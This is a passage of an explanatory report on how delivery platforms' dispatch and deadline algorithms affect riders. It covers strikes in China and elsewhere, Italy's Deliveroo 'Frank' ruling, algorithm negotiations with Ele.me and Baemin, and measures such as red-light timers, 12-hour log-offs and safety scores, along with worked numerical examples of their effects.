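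Riders quitting can make a tight deadline look reasonable. Suppose 100 riders deliver equally often on the same route, and 60 of them take 30 minutes while 40 take 40 minutes. The average is 34 minutes. If half of the slower riders quit because they keep paying late penalties, the average falls to 32.5 minutes, although nobody has sped up. A forecasting model that learns from recent trips would then predict faster deliveries, and its data would no longer include the riders who quit, whose times could have shown that it was wrong.

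### Complaints from customers who are watching a map

Customers' complaints get a quicker response than workers' objections, partly because platforms attach penalties to complaints. But customers judge riders by what the app shows them, mainly a dot on a map and a countdown. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 riders on Chinese platforms about this in *When Data Becomes Judgment*.

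Many of the customers judged the rider's character from the map. One saw that the dot had stopped moving and felt that the rider was stalling or busy with another order. Another watched a rider turn back shortly before reaching the destination and concluded that he was "playing tricks" by fitting in somebody else's delivery. The app doesn't show that a kitchen is late, that the platform has combined two orders or that the rider has lost phone signal, so customers blame the rider for delays that the platform or the restaurant may have caused.

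The riders knew that customers could follow them on a map and complain, so they changed how they rode. One avoided faster shortcuts through areas with no signal, because the customer would see the rider disappear from the map. Another would move a little when stuck in one place for a long time. A third sometimes went first to the order that looked most likely to draw a complaint, even if it was farther away. Meng and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, since riders improve how the delivery looks on the map at the expense of the delivery itself.

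Detours that riders take to stay visible could also corrupt the data that dispatch software learns from. Meituan's route predictor treats the routes riders took as the ones they prefer, so it would count such a detour as a preference for the longer route.

Forty interviews can't show how common these habits are, and some riders said they paid no attention to how they looked on the map. Still, the customers and riders wanted similar things. One customer didn't mind a late meal but wanted to know the reason. One rider wanted the app to record when riders arrive at and leave the restaurant, so that riders wouldn't have to keep explaining delays.

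Meng and colleagues suggest a button for reporting obstacles such as a closed road. The app would confirm the report to the customer only if another rider's movements nearby showed the same problem. This would make false reports difficult but would do little for the only rider in a queue for a hospital lift. The researchers have not tested the idea.

### Strikes in China

A strike shows the company that many people share an objection and will give up a day's pay over it. China Labour Bulletin counted 8 strikes by food-delivery riders in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 33 in the first half of 2019, according to The Nation. Chinese censors quickly remove news of labour disputes, so the true numbers are probably higher.

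About 90% of these strikes followed sudden pay cuts. After the Spring Festival in 2019, riders in several cities said their pay for a day's work had fallen from 230 yuan before the holiday to 130. Riders also objected to deadlines and dispatch rules. When Meituan's crowdsourced riders stopped work in Chongqing in May 2018, they objected to a new version of the app that fined them for refusing orders. They also said the time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery had fallen from 40 minutes to 36. Other strikers that summer complained that Meituan's map showed far shorter distances than other maps did.

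Riders often had nobody to put these demands to. Aiden Chau, a researcher at China Labour Bulletin, told The Nation that many had never seen their employer before they went on strike. "Companies say it's just the algorithm", Chau said, and riders didn't know how to respond because they knew nothing about it.

Meituan responded to some strikes by blacklisting the strikers, according to China Labour Bulletin. In April 2023, riders in Shanwei, in Guangdong province, stopped work after the company cut subsidies and lowered fees to as little as 3.80 yuan an order. It also charged riders 50 yuan a day for failing to log in during heavy rain. Meituan brought in riders from elsewhere and offered them free food and lodging, 10 yuan an order, at least 200 yuan a day and no deductions for complaints.

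The replacements got more than twice the lowest fee that had led to the strike and were exempt from some of the penalties. The company clearly understood that riders cared about pay, but it chose to spend money on ending the strike. Paying newcomers well for a few days is much cheaper than permanently raising everyone's fee.

Strikes became less frequent from 2020, and China Labour Bulletin gives several reasons. The platforms cut fees less sharply, which would mean that riders had less to complain about. The other reasons would not mean that. Pandemic restrictions kept riders from meeting each other, and many people who had lost other jobs started delivering and were more worried about keeping the work than about what it paid.

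Chen Guojiang tried to organise riders in a way that would outlast a strike. He ran an alliance of riders through chat groups, published videos about their work and helped people find legal advice. On 18 February 2021, he and others protested about a holiday bonus of up to 8,200 yuan that Ele.me had offered to riders who stayed in Beijing to work. The bonus had seven weekly stages, and the target rose so steeply in the sixth that many riders couldn't reach it.

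Ele.me apologised the next day and promised extra payments. The objection was specific and easy to check, and riders probably had more influence than usual because the company needed them during the holiday. Police detained Chen on 28 February, nine days after the apology. They formally arrested him in April for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that Chinese police often use against activists. He reappeared in January 2022 in a 34-second video that showed he was free. The alliance had stopped operating by 2023.

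China Labour Bulletin thinks the alliance's success probably led to the arrest. Riders lost the person who had been collecting their complaints and taking them to the companies. The arrest is also a reason not to treat a low number of strikes as a sign that the software has improved.

### Strikes elsewhere

Outside China, strikes in 2026 were also largely about pay. Hundreds of riders and drivers in Mexico stopped work for two hours on 15 May, according to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026). They wanted fair rates, an end to unjustified account closures and a collective agreement with Uber, DiDi and Rappi. In Greece, 14 unions took part in a stoppage in October, according to To Vima's *Greek Food Delivery Workers Stage Four-Hour Strike* (2026). They wanted higher pay and more openness from the platforms.

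A stoppage of two to four hours attracts attention, but in the dispatch data it would look much like an ordinary shortage of riders, and the software would keep looking for whoever was still available. Strikers therefore have to reach managers through journalists or a union, and their demands are more useful to managers than the gap in deliveries.

Riders may also go offline when negotiation has failed. Thorne's *Takealot delivery drivers switch off apps in Pretoria* (2026) reports that nearly 40 delivery drivers for the online retailer Takealot switched off their apps in October after almost six months of talks. They said the basic rate had stayed at 27.50 rand per parcel for more than four years while fuel and maintenance costs rose. The following month, hundreds of riders demonstrated in Toronto over pay, long hours and dangerous conditions, according to *From Amsterdam to Toronto, Uber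 workers fight back* (2026), an article in the campaigning socialist publication Socialist.ca.

Workers who organise may also risk their earnings. In South Korea, delivery workers for the retailer Coupang allege that they were given smaller delivery zones after they formed a union and lost income as a result, according to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*. Such allegations are hard to prove without the company's data, because zones can also shrink when demand changes or new workers arrive.

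### The Frank ranking

Deliveroo's Italian booking system penalized strikers without anyone having to decide to. The system, called Frank, calculated how many riders Deliveroo would need the following week and offered them shifts to book. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, explains how it worked and why a court in Bologna ruled against it.

Riders with the highest scores could start booking at 11 am, the next group at 3 pm and the rest at 5 pm, when they got whatever shifts were left. The score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift and didn't log in within the first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often the rider was available at the busiest times, between 8 and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday. Riders could cancel without losing points up to 24 hours before the shift.

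A rider who missed a Friday evening shift to join a strike at a few hours' notice would lower their reliability and lose a chance to raise their participation score. If the rider then dropped to the 5 pm group, others might already have taken the next weekend's evening shifts. That would make the participation score harder to rebuild, so one strike could affect a rider's bookings for several weeks.

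Three local branches of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, took the case to court in December 2019. They argued that the ranking did not account for the reason for an absence, so it treated riders who were on strike, were sick or had a sick child the same as riders who hadn't bothered to come.

Deliveroo replied that strikers could avoid losing points by logging in for the shift and then making no deliveries. The judge rejected this because riders had to travel to their work zone to log in, and going to work is incompatible with being on strike. According to testimony, Deliveroo could also protect a rider's score after certain accidents or a technical fault, so it could take a rider's reasons into account when it wanted to. It offered no evidence in court of how the algorithm worked.

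On 31 December 2020, the court ruled that Deliveroo's system indirectly discriminated against riders for their beliefs, which it took to include support for a union. A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts a particular group at a disadvantage, so the unions didn't have to prove that Deliveroo had set out to punish strikers. The court ordered the company to publicise the decision, change its algorithm and pay €50,000, according to IOE's *Italy*, a summary from an international employers' organisation.

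The CGIL called the ruling "an epochal turning point" (Lomas, 2021, *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*). The ruling had little direct effect on riders' bookings because Deliveroo had stopped using the system two months earlier. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision, but the dates alone can't show it. The ruling matters more as a precedent that a company can be liable for what its software fails to take into account.

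In these cases, courts are the only recipients of complaints that a company cannot ignore. But the court took more than a year to rule on a single feature, too late for anyone who had lost shifts in the meantime. Judges can also deal only with harms that the law recognises. The Italian constitution includes a right to strike, but riders have no comparable right against a deadline that is four minutes too short.

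### Measuring the software from outside

Many arguments about dispatch remain unresolved because only the company has the data. Moon reported that South Korea's Rider Union and the delivery app Baemin disagreed publicly in February 2020 about fees and how the app offered jobs. Koo complains that riders can't even see the platform's record of how long they have worked. This makes it harder for them to claim compensation for an injury or prove that they are employees, and some have had to use old chat messages with managers as evidence.

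Riders can prove some objections themselves, such as being paid for less distance than they travelled, by recording the trip on a phone. Park Jeong-hun of the Rider Union pointed out that Korean apps calculated fees from the straight-line distance, even when a mountain or river was in the way, according to Blue Roof Politics' *"We are not Data!" Exclaim the Workers for Delivery Platforms*. If a customer is 1 kilometre away across a river and the nearest bridge is 1.5 kilometres upstream, the rider travels 4 kilometres and is paid for 1.

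It is hard to tell whether automatic dispatch leaves riders better or worse off, because a rider who earns less one day may just have had a quiet day. The Rider Union ran its own test of AI dispatch in 2021. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker* describes a more formal experiment, in which researchers recruited members of one of Asia's largest riders' unions. They randomly assigned some riders to take the jobs the AI gave them, some to choose from a list the AI had drawn up, and some to work without it. Random assignment keeps quiet days from systematically favouring one group, and recruiting through a union meant the researchers didn't have to rely on the platform to choose participants.

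Drivers in Europe can also use data protection law to request the records a company holds about them, including details of individual trips. One driver's trips prove little about a pricing system, but the records become much more useful when many drivers combine them, as British drivers did for the study of Uber's pay and fares by Binns and colleagues.

Campaigners in San Francisco surveyed more than 2,500 Uber drivers about how the company sets fares, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. A survey can show that drivers find their pay confusing, but not how the company divides each fare.

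Companies still control what the records contain and when drivers get them. Uber's records, for example, lacked a year of passengers' fares. Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, a letter that 12 organisations sent to Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber in January 2025, says that platforms have been fined millions of euros, including for obstructing drivers who tried to enforce their rights.

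The letter asked for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, an explanation for every automated decision, and permission for outsiders to test the software. Testing would add the most because it could show what the system would have done if a driver had refused the previous job, whereas a trip record shows only what it did to that driver.

### Negotiating over the algorithm

Getting a company to negotiate can take years. Tokyo's labour commission (2022), apparently in a case about Uber Eats, ordered two companies to bargain in good faith with a union that had first asked for talks three years earlier. Such an order requires a company to negotiate but not to agree to anything. In South Korea's platform industry, all pay negotiations had broken down by the end of 2024 because neither side would compromise on the amount, according to Park Su-min (2025) in *플랫폼 산업 노사관계 실태 분석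 및 평가*.

A South Korean union did better when it asked for a change in the software. Baemin was testing Roadrunner, an app that required riders to book their working hours in advance, in two cities near Seoul. The company said its trial data proved the app's benefits, while the Rider Union rallied against it, according to Asia Economy's *Baemin's 'Roadrunner' Faces Divided Opinions*. Another union, the Delivery Platform Workers Union, had been demanding that Baemin remove the booking feature since talks began in September 2025.

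In April 2026, Baemin's logistics company agreed to drop its schedule request feature, which riders used to book shifts, according to Asia Economy's *Baemin Abolishes "Roadrunner" Schedule Request Feature*. Riders in the trial would be able to work without booking, and the company's next app would not include the feature. The union had argued that booking threatened riders' freedom to choose their hours, although scheduled shifts can also reduce unpaid waiting. The feature was still on trial, which probably helped, because removing it cost the company much less than paying a higher fee for every order would have.

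In China, Meituan's main approach has been to explain its software. It began by outlining its delivery times in September 2021, and has since set up an advisory committee and published 11 rounds of disclosure. Riders who know the rules can make better-informed complaints. But disclosure only gives riders information from the company, and the company remains free to reject its advisers' advice.

Ele.me has gone further and signed agreements. *饿了么举行年度协商算法恳谈会* (勃潺, 2025), on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that the first was dated 25 April 2025 and covered Shanghai. The agreement has 33 articles and deals with the algorithms for pay, dispatch, delivery times and routes. Nine rider representatives attended the consultation meeting, along with the company's engineers, restaurants, customers and security guards from housing compounds.

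Joint discussion brought out conflicts that an appeal about a single order would not. Riders said it was hard to stop for a break during the lunch and dinner rush and suggested that the system set aside time for one. Restaurants objected that longer compulsory breaks would leave more finished meals waiting on the counter. The parties settled on a feature that reminds riders of their right to rest and lets them choose when. This seems a weak solution, since riders had said that choosing to stop was the difficulty.

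Other promises dealt more directly with what the software optimizes. Ele.me agreed to cap the riding speed it uses to calculate delivery times. If the cap is low enough to be lawful and safe, it would work much like the 36-minute floor in the earlier example, but 勃潺's article doesn't give the speed.

A national agreement followed on 10 September 2025. By then, Ele.me had held nine provincial meetings and sorted nearly 10,000 comments into 217 issues, according to *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士 饿了么签订平台算法和劳动规则协议* (勃潺, 2025). The company said it had resolved 72 issues and answered another 136 while still working on improvements, which leaves nine unaccounted for.

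By this count, Ele.me had resolved a third of the issues. But the count weights every issue equally, so a badly placed button could count as much as the fee for each delivery. A better measure would be how many riders each issue affected, or how many of the 10,000 comments concerned something the company later fixed.

Eleven people represented the more than 4 million riders covered by the agreement. They came from nine provinces and cities, but 勃潺 doesn't report who chose them. Some of the Shanghai representatives were former riders who had become station managers. They would know the work well, but a manager whose station depends on its on-time rate may not want what the riders there want.

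China's official trade unions witnessed the Shanghai agreement, but they may not have given the riders much independent support. China Labour Bulletin had concluded two years earlier that official unions were signing up riders without really bargaining for them. Xiao Shuixian, who chairs Ele.me's union, is also the company's Communist Party secretary, and he spoke for the company when it announced both agreements.

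Representatives of both sides signed the Shanghai agreement to bring it into effect, but some clauses in the two texts bind the company more firmly than others. The national text sets a fairly precise standard for crowdsourced riders, whose hourly pay, including bonuses, must not fall below the local minimum wage when they work normally. Under other clauses, Ele.me will phase out late fines "gradually", or give more weight to roadworks and bad weather in dispatch, by an unspecified amount. 勃潺 mentions no penalty for breaking the agreement and no outside check on the 72 issues that the company calls resolved.

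Riders can easily check some of these promises. The Shanghai agreement requires the app to show how it calculates the fee for each order, and anyone with the app can see whether it does. Riders in South Korea can likewise see whether they still have to book their hours. But nobody can tell from a phone whether the software now gives more weight to roadworks. Checking that would require access to the system, or trip records from a large number of riders before and after the change.

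## What platforms changed, and whether it worked

On 9 September 2020, the day after *Renwu* published its investigation, both big Chinese platforms promised riders more time. Ele.me announced a button that would let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes, and said it would stop punishing riders for late deliveries if they had good records. Hours later, Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer so riders could slow down in traffic, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*.

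Ele.me's button helped riders only if a customer volunteered to wait, whereas Meituan's promise didn't depend on the customer. *Help the food delivery couriers out*, a post on the University of Amsterdam blog Masters of Media, objected that the button passed the responsibility to customers, since anyone who didn't press it could seem to blame for the rider's haste. The objection is a good one, because Ele.me knew how tight each deadline was and the customer did not. The button was also of little use to a rider with several orders, because if one of three customers agreed to wait, the rider still had to hurry for the other two.

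One commenter on Weibo predicted that riders would use the extra minutes to take more orders instead of slowing down. Dispatch software could also give riders more orders without their choosing it. Suppose that adding a new order to a rider's route would make an existing order four minutes late. The time score penalizes lateness, so the software may give the new order to someone else. With eight more minutes allowed, the existing order would arrive four minutes early, the penalty would disappear and the rider would get the new order too.

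How long a buffer lasts depends on whether the platform adds it once or to every new forecast. In the earlier example of a deadline that settles at 35 minutes, adding eight minutes once raises it to 43, but three rounds of retraining bring it back below 37. Adding eight minutes to every new forecast would have a lasting effect. It is unclear which Meituan did, and riders' favourable comments to Chen and colleagues the following year don't show what effect the buffer had on its own.

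Limiting how many orders a rider can carry would help keep a buffer from being filled with another delivery. By May 2026, Meituan, Taobao Instant Commerce and JD.com had set such limits, according to Workers' Daily's *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026). Riders can adjust their own maximum within the platform's limit. The article doesn't include the figures, but a limit of 12 orders, like the one at Jin Zhuangzhuang's station, would rarely protect anyone.

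### Taking unlawful trips out of the data

Platforms in Shanghai have also removed trips that were obviously too short, and trips that involved traffic violations, from the data used to train their forecasting models, according to a 2025 reply from the city's market regulator to a local legislator (上海市市场监督管理局, *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复*).

This is the closest thing to official evidence for the loop that Sun Ping described. The regulator presents shrinking delivery times as a public concern but doesn't confirm that the times shrank. However, if the platforms removed unlawful trips from the data, the data must have included them before.

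Deleting unlawful trips works only as well as the platform can detect them. Suppose 60 of 100 riders break traffic rules and take 34 minutes, while the other 40 obey them and take 38. The average is 35.6 minutes. Deleting every unlawful trip raises it to 38, but deleting only half of them raises it to 36.3. Recording every trip as at least 36 minutes, the lawful minimum in the earlier example, would raise it to 36.8 without the platform having to detect any violations.

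Shanghai's platforms also give riders at least 30 minutes for short deliveries before counting them as late, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). This fixed minimum can't shrink when riders speed up, but it doesn't affect longer trips whose deadlines are already above 30 minutes.

Other changes deal with delays that riders can't control. Meituan said that in 2025 it stopped counting delays against riders when they were caused by late kitchens, slow lifts in tall buildings or the walk through housing blocks without lifts, according to Beijing News's *“红灯停表”试点征求建议，美团：安全和收入不应成为骑手的选择题* (2026). These changes make the on-time rate a better measure of the rider's own work. They also cost the company little, which may be why it has made so many of them.

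### Points in place of fines

Meituan replaced late fines with points in stages. It had done so in 80 cities by December 2024, TechNode reported. In August 2025 it announced the end of all late fines, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团无锡年度安全骑手获8888元“不闯红灯”奖* (2026). Riders now lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones. Taobao has a similar system. JD.com was still reducing its fines in May 2026. In September 2026, one of its full-time riders said he could be up to seven minutes late without a penalty, which gives riders more time but keeps a cut-off.

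Losing points is still a penalty if points affect future orders, and it can cost a rider more than a fine. In 2020, a crowdsourced rider lost half the fee for a late order, or four yuan on an eight-yuan delivery. If a lower score instead reduced orders by 2% for a week, a rider who would have delivered 280 orders that week would lose five or six, worth about 45 yuan. But if the rider can earn the points back through punctual deliveries before dropping a level, an occasional late delivery may cost nothing.

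It is unclear how much lateness now affects the orders a rider gets. Meituan rates riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation says the safety score is the main one that affects dispatch. Zhou Yunchuan, who leads a team of riders in Chongqing, told Workers' Daily that riders who work harder get higher priority for good orders, so many start early and work long hours to keep their advantage. If Zhou is right, the scoring system may have reduced the pressure to be punctual without reducing the pressure to work long days.

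Points are also harder to dispute than fines. A rider can see a four-yuan deduction and appeal it, but has no way to tell when the points system has cut their orders from 40 to 39.

Li reports that traffic violations and accidents involving riders in Shanghai fell after Taobao revised its algorithm, but gives no figures. One rider, Che Zhenyu, said that the app used to send riders against traffic and that this had not happened to him since the revision. Taobao had also changed its pay formula, its deadlines for long trips and the way it combined orders. Even exact accident figures couldn't separate the effect of ending fines from the effect of better maps.

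### Logging riders off after 12 hours

In December 2024, Meituan began limiting riders' working time across China. The app reminds riders to rest after eight hours and logs them off after 12. Only time with an active order counts, so a rider who spends three hours waiting between orders can be out for 15 hours before reaching the limit.

Wan Denghui, a rider who posts videos about his work, reached the 12-hour limit and was forced to log off more than 200 times in a little over a year. He told Workers' Daily that he had worked so much because he needed the money, and that he was now less tired and had more time for things he enjoyed. The limit evidently shortened his days, but he still made deliveries for 12 hours on more than 200 of them.

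Very few riders work as long as Wan. According to Meituan, riders average five to six hours a day, and 0.54% of them reach the limit on a given day, or 5,400 of every million at work. The share who reach it is 57% lower in the slow season than in the busy one, so the limit mostly takes effect when orders are plentiful and riders lose the most pay by stopping. At five orders an hour and eight yuan an order, a rider who would have worked for 14 hours loses 80 yuan a day. Xu Pengfei, who manages a Meituan station in Beijing, said that some riders ask him to lift the limit in busy periods, but he can only encourage them to rest.

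Riders can get around a company's limit on working hours by switching to another company's app. The first company then records the rider as resting, even though they are in their thirteenth hour of work. Many riders work for several platforms, but nobody has published a count of how many switch after a forced log-off. A shared record of hours would close this loophole, but rival companies would have to exchange data on every rider.

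Limiting hours doesn't limit how hard people work during them. Zhou has delivered as many as 143 orders in a day, which comes to one every five minutes over 12 hours. Yuan Zhe, an economist at Zhejiang University, suggests also measuring how long riders work without a break and how much they work in peak hours or bad weather, and checking whether late deliveries and complaints increase as the day goes on. He also proposes weekly or monthly limits, because fatigue accumulates. These measures would track fatigue better than a count of hours does, though a rider who hurries when tired might not be late more often.

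Nothing published shows whether logging riders off after 12 hours prevents crashes. Meituan could measure how risk changes over a shift by dividing the injury claims in each hour of a shift by the number of riders still working. If the claim rate starts to climb after eight hours, a 12-hour limit is too late.

### Pausing the clock at red lights

In January 2022, Li Sai, a Meituan rider in Beijing, suggested that the app add a minute for every traffic light, and several other riders made similar proposals. That year, Meituan began adding the average wait at lights to delivery times, first in Shenzhen and then nationwide, according to 马江博说趋势's *等红灯不再扣时间，系统开始替骑手“停表”* (2026), an admiring commentary on the project. In 2025, Meituan started predicting the lights on each route and assigning orders to riders who had enough time for them. On 31 July 2026, it launched a timer for the actual wait at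 lights, together with the police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai.

The timer uses real-time signal data from the traffic police and the position, direction and route from the rider's phone. When the software detects that the rider has stopped at a red light, it starts counting. Once the rider completes the order, it adds the total to the latest permitted delivery time. A rider with several orders gets the time on all of them. Chen Dan, a rider in Suzhou, waited at red lights for 2 minutes and 9 seconds during one order, and the software had added 4 minutes to her next order by the time she finished it, according to CCTV's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026).

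It is hard for the software to tell when a rider is waiting at a red light. A phone's reported position can drift across a junction, and e-bikes often have their own signals. If the light is red for riders going straight and green for those turning left, the software also has to know where the rider is going. For this reason, Meituan's timer works only with the app's navigation open. Experienced riders often leave navigation closed because they know the way, so they get no extra time, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026).

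Meituan had added an average of 63 seconds to 25.86 million orders by 12 November, according to IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”单均补时63秒登上热搜，已覆盖1847万笔订单* (2026). The same article gives a later but lower running total of 18.47 million, from Meituan's account for riders, so the two figures must count different things or one is out of date. The larger figure is about 246,000 orders a day, or roughly 0.3% of what Meituan handles.

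Those 63 seconds may not all be extra time. Deadlines already included an average wait at lights, and if Meituan removed it when it introduced the timer, the typical deadline may be no longer than before. The timer would still remove the advantage of running a light. With an average allowance, a rider who runs a 60-second light gains 60 seconds on the deadline, because the allowance is the same either way. With the timer, the 60 seconds are added only if the rider waits.

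Running a red light still gets the rider to the next order a minute sooner, so piece pay remains a reason to do it. Teng Lei, who has ridden for ten years, admitted that he used to run lights when the road was clear so that he could deliver more orders and earn more. He said he now does it much less, because he has five or six orders in hand and waiting at a light extends the deadline for all of them. The deadline seems to have mattered more to him than the extra earnings. Meituan's project manager in Beijing also said that some riders in Suzhou had taken more orders since the launch, so part of the added time may have gone into extra deliveries, as the Weibo commenter predicted in 2020.

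The platforms have also changed the arrival time that customers see, which now assumes an average speed of no more than 15 km/h, Sixth Tone reported. A 3-kilometre ride takes 12 minutes at that speed and about 7 minutes at the legal limit of 25 km/h. The extra time may be smaller in practice, because an average speed may include stops. In the Australian trial, in which most riders drove cars, the average was about 14 km/h. The cap should still lead to fewer calls from customers who think an order is late when the rider has ten minutes left.

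### Did the timer make riding safer?

The police and one delivery station have published these results:

| Place and period | Measure | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| One Suzhou station, first 20 days | Red-light running | −20.9% |
| Urban Suzhou, nearly a month | Riders' red-light violations | −27.5% |
| Urban Suzhou, nearly a month | Crashes involving riders | −12.4% |
| Hangzhou, about two months | Traffic police calls involving riders | −21.5% |

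The Suzhou crash figure is the most important because it measures harm and comes from the police rather than a platform. In the first half of 2026, the whole city had more than 6,800 crashes involving riders, or about 1,130 a month. A 12.4% fall from that level would be about 140 fewer crashes a month. Urban Suzhou accounts for only part of the total, but even with half as many crashes, a 12.4% fall would be unlikely to happen by chance.

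Other changes besides the timer could have reduced crashes. Suzhou announced the timer as part of a package, according to 紫牛新闻's *全国首创！苏州新规为外卖骑手“松绑” ，等红灯计入配送时长* (2026). The package included a compulsory rest after four hours of continuous work, a forced log-off after 12, and safety points that riders could exchange for money, meals and medical check-ups. Xinhua reported that the city would also reward riders who had no violations in a month. A change in the weather or the number of orders could also have reduced crashes. Recorded violations also depend on how many officers are watching, and the police are not neutral evaluators because they helped to launch the timer.

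The Hangzhou figure is weaker evidence. 盛 and 李 (2026), in *涉外卖警情下降21.5%，试点两个多月，杭州“红灯停表”实现扩面升级*, report a 21.5% fall in delivery-related police calls across the whole city, although only two districts had the timer. If those districts normally account for a quarter of the calls, and calls elsewhere stayed the same, calls in the two districts would have had to fall by 86%. Something else probably reduced calls across the city.

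Hangzhou extended the timer to seven more districts and to all three big platforms on 25 November, and other cities are joining at different times. Researchers could therefore already make a much better comparison, between crashes in places that have the timer and crashes in places that don't have it yet. They could also check whether violations by ordinary e-bike riders fell at the same junctions. If those fell just as much, better enforcement or weather would be a more likely explanation than the timer.

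The timer makes up only for delays at traffic lights. CCTV followed Li Haohan, a rider in Wuxi, who reached a customer's door with three minutes left and had to phone repeatedly before anyone answered. The software then added 1 minute and 29 seconds for the lights on the way. A longer wait at the door would have used up the extra time, and CCTV notes that riders who lose time waiting for food or in housing compounds may still try to make it up on the road.

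The timer may also distract riders. In Beijing Daily's *"红灯停表"让守规矩的骑手不再"吃亏"* (2026), a reporter who accompanied Li Xincang, a Meituan rider in Beijing, found that the message about the light often appeared only four or five seconds before he reached the stop line, in rather small text. Li suggested a spoken message, and Meituan said it would introduce one the following week.

Wuxi also tried changing the vehicle. It put 460 purpose-built delivery mopeds on the road, registered them as motor vehicles and let riders take the licence test without a training course. Police recorded three violations in three months. At the rate for Suzhou's riders in early 2026, 460 riders would have had about 220. The Wuxi riders may have been unusually careful, and some of the mopeds may have joined late, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

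### Dispatch that counts riders' time

The timer corrects a deadline after a delay has happened, while Weng and Yu's dispatch method tries to prevent delays at the restaurant. It minimizes riders' average wait there, but keeps the average time that finished food waits for a rider within a limit, T*.

In their model of one restaurant, orders arrive at random and the kitchen cooks them one at a time. The platform sends riders at a rate λ, measured in riders per order, and stops when d riders are already waiting. With ρ = 1/λ, the average waits are

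food: ρ^(d+1) / (1 − ρ)

riders: d − (ρ − ρ^(d+1)) / (1 − ρ)

Time here is in units of the average gap between orders. The platform first finds the smallest d that keeps the food's wait within T*, then sends riders as slowly as the limit allows.

Slightly reducing the time that finished food waits can make riders wait much longer. In Weng and Yu's settings, the kitchen and the supply of riders can each handle 1.5 times the normal number of orders. If an order arrives every two minutes and finished food may wait only 12 seconds on average, the best policy keeps up to eight riders at the restaurant, and each waits about 12 minutes. If the food may wait two minutes, the limit falls to two riders, and each waits about 1.7 minutes. The longer limit delays the customer's meal by less than two minutes and shortens each rider's wait by about ten.

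Weng and Yu prove that, with a limited supply of riders and demanding customers, both waits can't be close to zero. But some policies make riders wait longer than necessary. In their simulations, a well-chosen λ cut riders' waiting to a quarter of what other choices produced, for the same promise to customers. When the restaurant also told the platform how many finished meals were on the counter, total waiting for orders fell by as much as half without making riders wait longer.

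The model doesn't include riding speed or crashes, so any safety benefit is an assumption. Riders who save ten minutes can ride more slowly, but the platform can also give them another order. Riders also reach the restaurant instantly in the model. A real platform might shorten the measured wait by leaving riders on a street corner without an order, where their time is still unpaid.

In their Dutch study, Kavta and colleagues suggest building safety into navigation instead. A route planner could add a penalty for risk to each route's travel time and recommend the route with the lowest total. The safer routes in their survey took about ten minutes longer than the familiar ones. A rider who normally makes three 20-minute deliveries an hour would make only two if each took ten minutes longer. If the usual fee were €4 per delivery, a €1 bonus for each safer trip would not make up for the lost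 delivery, because the rider would earn €10 an hour instead of €12.

The researchers also had to invent the percentages by which the safer routes reduced the chance of an accident or a close call. They don't specify how a platform would calculate these from traffic, road design and other factors. Including close calls let them use larger percentages, but platforms don't record close calls, so a working version would need a substitute, such as sudden braking.

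In *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy*, Dalal, Chiem and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 riders, restaurant owners, customers and administrators of Nosh, a small delivery service in Colorado. Nosh runs on several pieces of software that don't always work together, so it relies on people to step in when something breaks. A rider can ignore a suggested route because the road is closed, for example, whereas the researchers say that large platforms tend to punish such decisions. Interviewees said they had joined for more control, more financial security and local support.

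Nosh has no stated formula for weighing speed against riders' interests, and the interviews don't measure delivery times or crashes. Nosh's small customer base makes it a risky choice for riders and restaurants. But a large platform's size alone doesn't rule out using human dispatchers to help riders. If one in every thousand of Meituan's 90 million daily orders needed five minutes of a dispatcher's attention, the work would take about 940 people on eight-hour shifts. Whether they would help riders depends on their instructions. Jin's station also had human dispatchers, but one of its riders still ended up with 26 orders at once.

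### Safety scores and phone tracking

Platforms have begun to measure safety. Meituan's safety score combines traffic violations, accidents and service. Riders with low scores may get fewer orders or have to attend training, while those with high scores get priority. In Beijing and Shenzhen, a high score also brings a higher level and better benefits. Safety now affects dispatch, which is a large change from the objectives that Liang and colleagues described. But the score is a proxy for safety, so it can rise without riders becoming safer.

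A score that counts accidents gives riders a reason to hide them. A legislator in Shanghai complained that platforms were using insurance claims to rate riders and linking the ratings to how many orders they received. The city's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) confirmed in its reply that accidents count towards Meituan's score, but didn't say whether claims do. If they do, a rider with a sprained wrist may decide to pay for treatment rather than file a claim and lose more money in orders. The platform's recorded accident rate would then fall without anyone being safer, and claims would become a poor measure of how deadlines affect safety.

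Scores can also penalise riders for working more. A rider who covers 100 kilometres a day will have more accidents than one who covers 20 with equal care. Dividing accidents by distance would correct this, but individual riders have so few accidents that the result would mostly reflect luck.

Platforms in Shanghai analyse riders' GPS traces, combine them with police warnings and suspend riders they consider high-risk, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation (上海市市场监督管理局). In Beijing, Li Xincang said that Meituan monitors red-light running, wrong-way riding and speeding. Riders who commit these violations too often must attend a training session, which takes an hour or two including travel. Those who don't attend can't take orders the following week.

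Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many riders. Suppose riders run the light on 50 of every 1,000 occasions, and the software catches 45 of these but also flags 2% of the 950 lawful ones. Then 19 of its 64 flags, or about 30%, are false. Position errors make it hard to establish whether a rider waited. A rider who isn't credited for waiting loses a minute, but a false violation can contribute to a suspension, so the platform needs stronger evidence to record a violation than to credit a wait.

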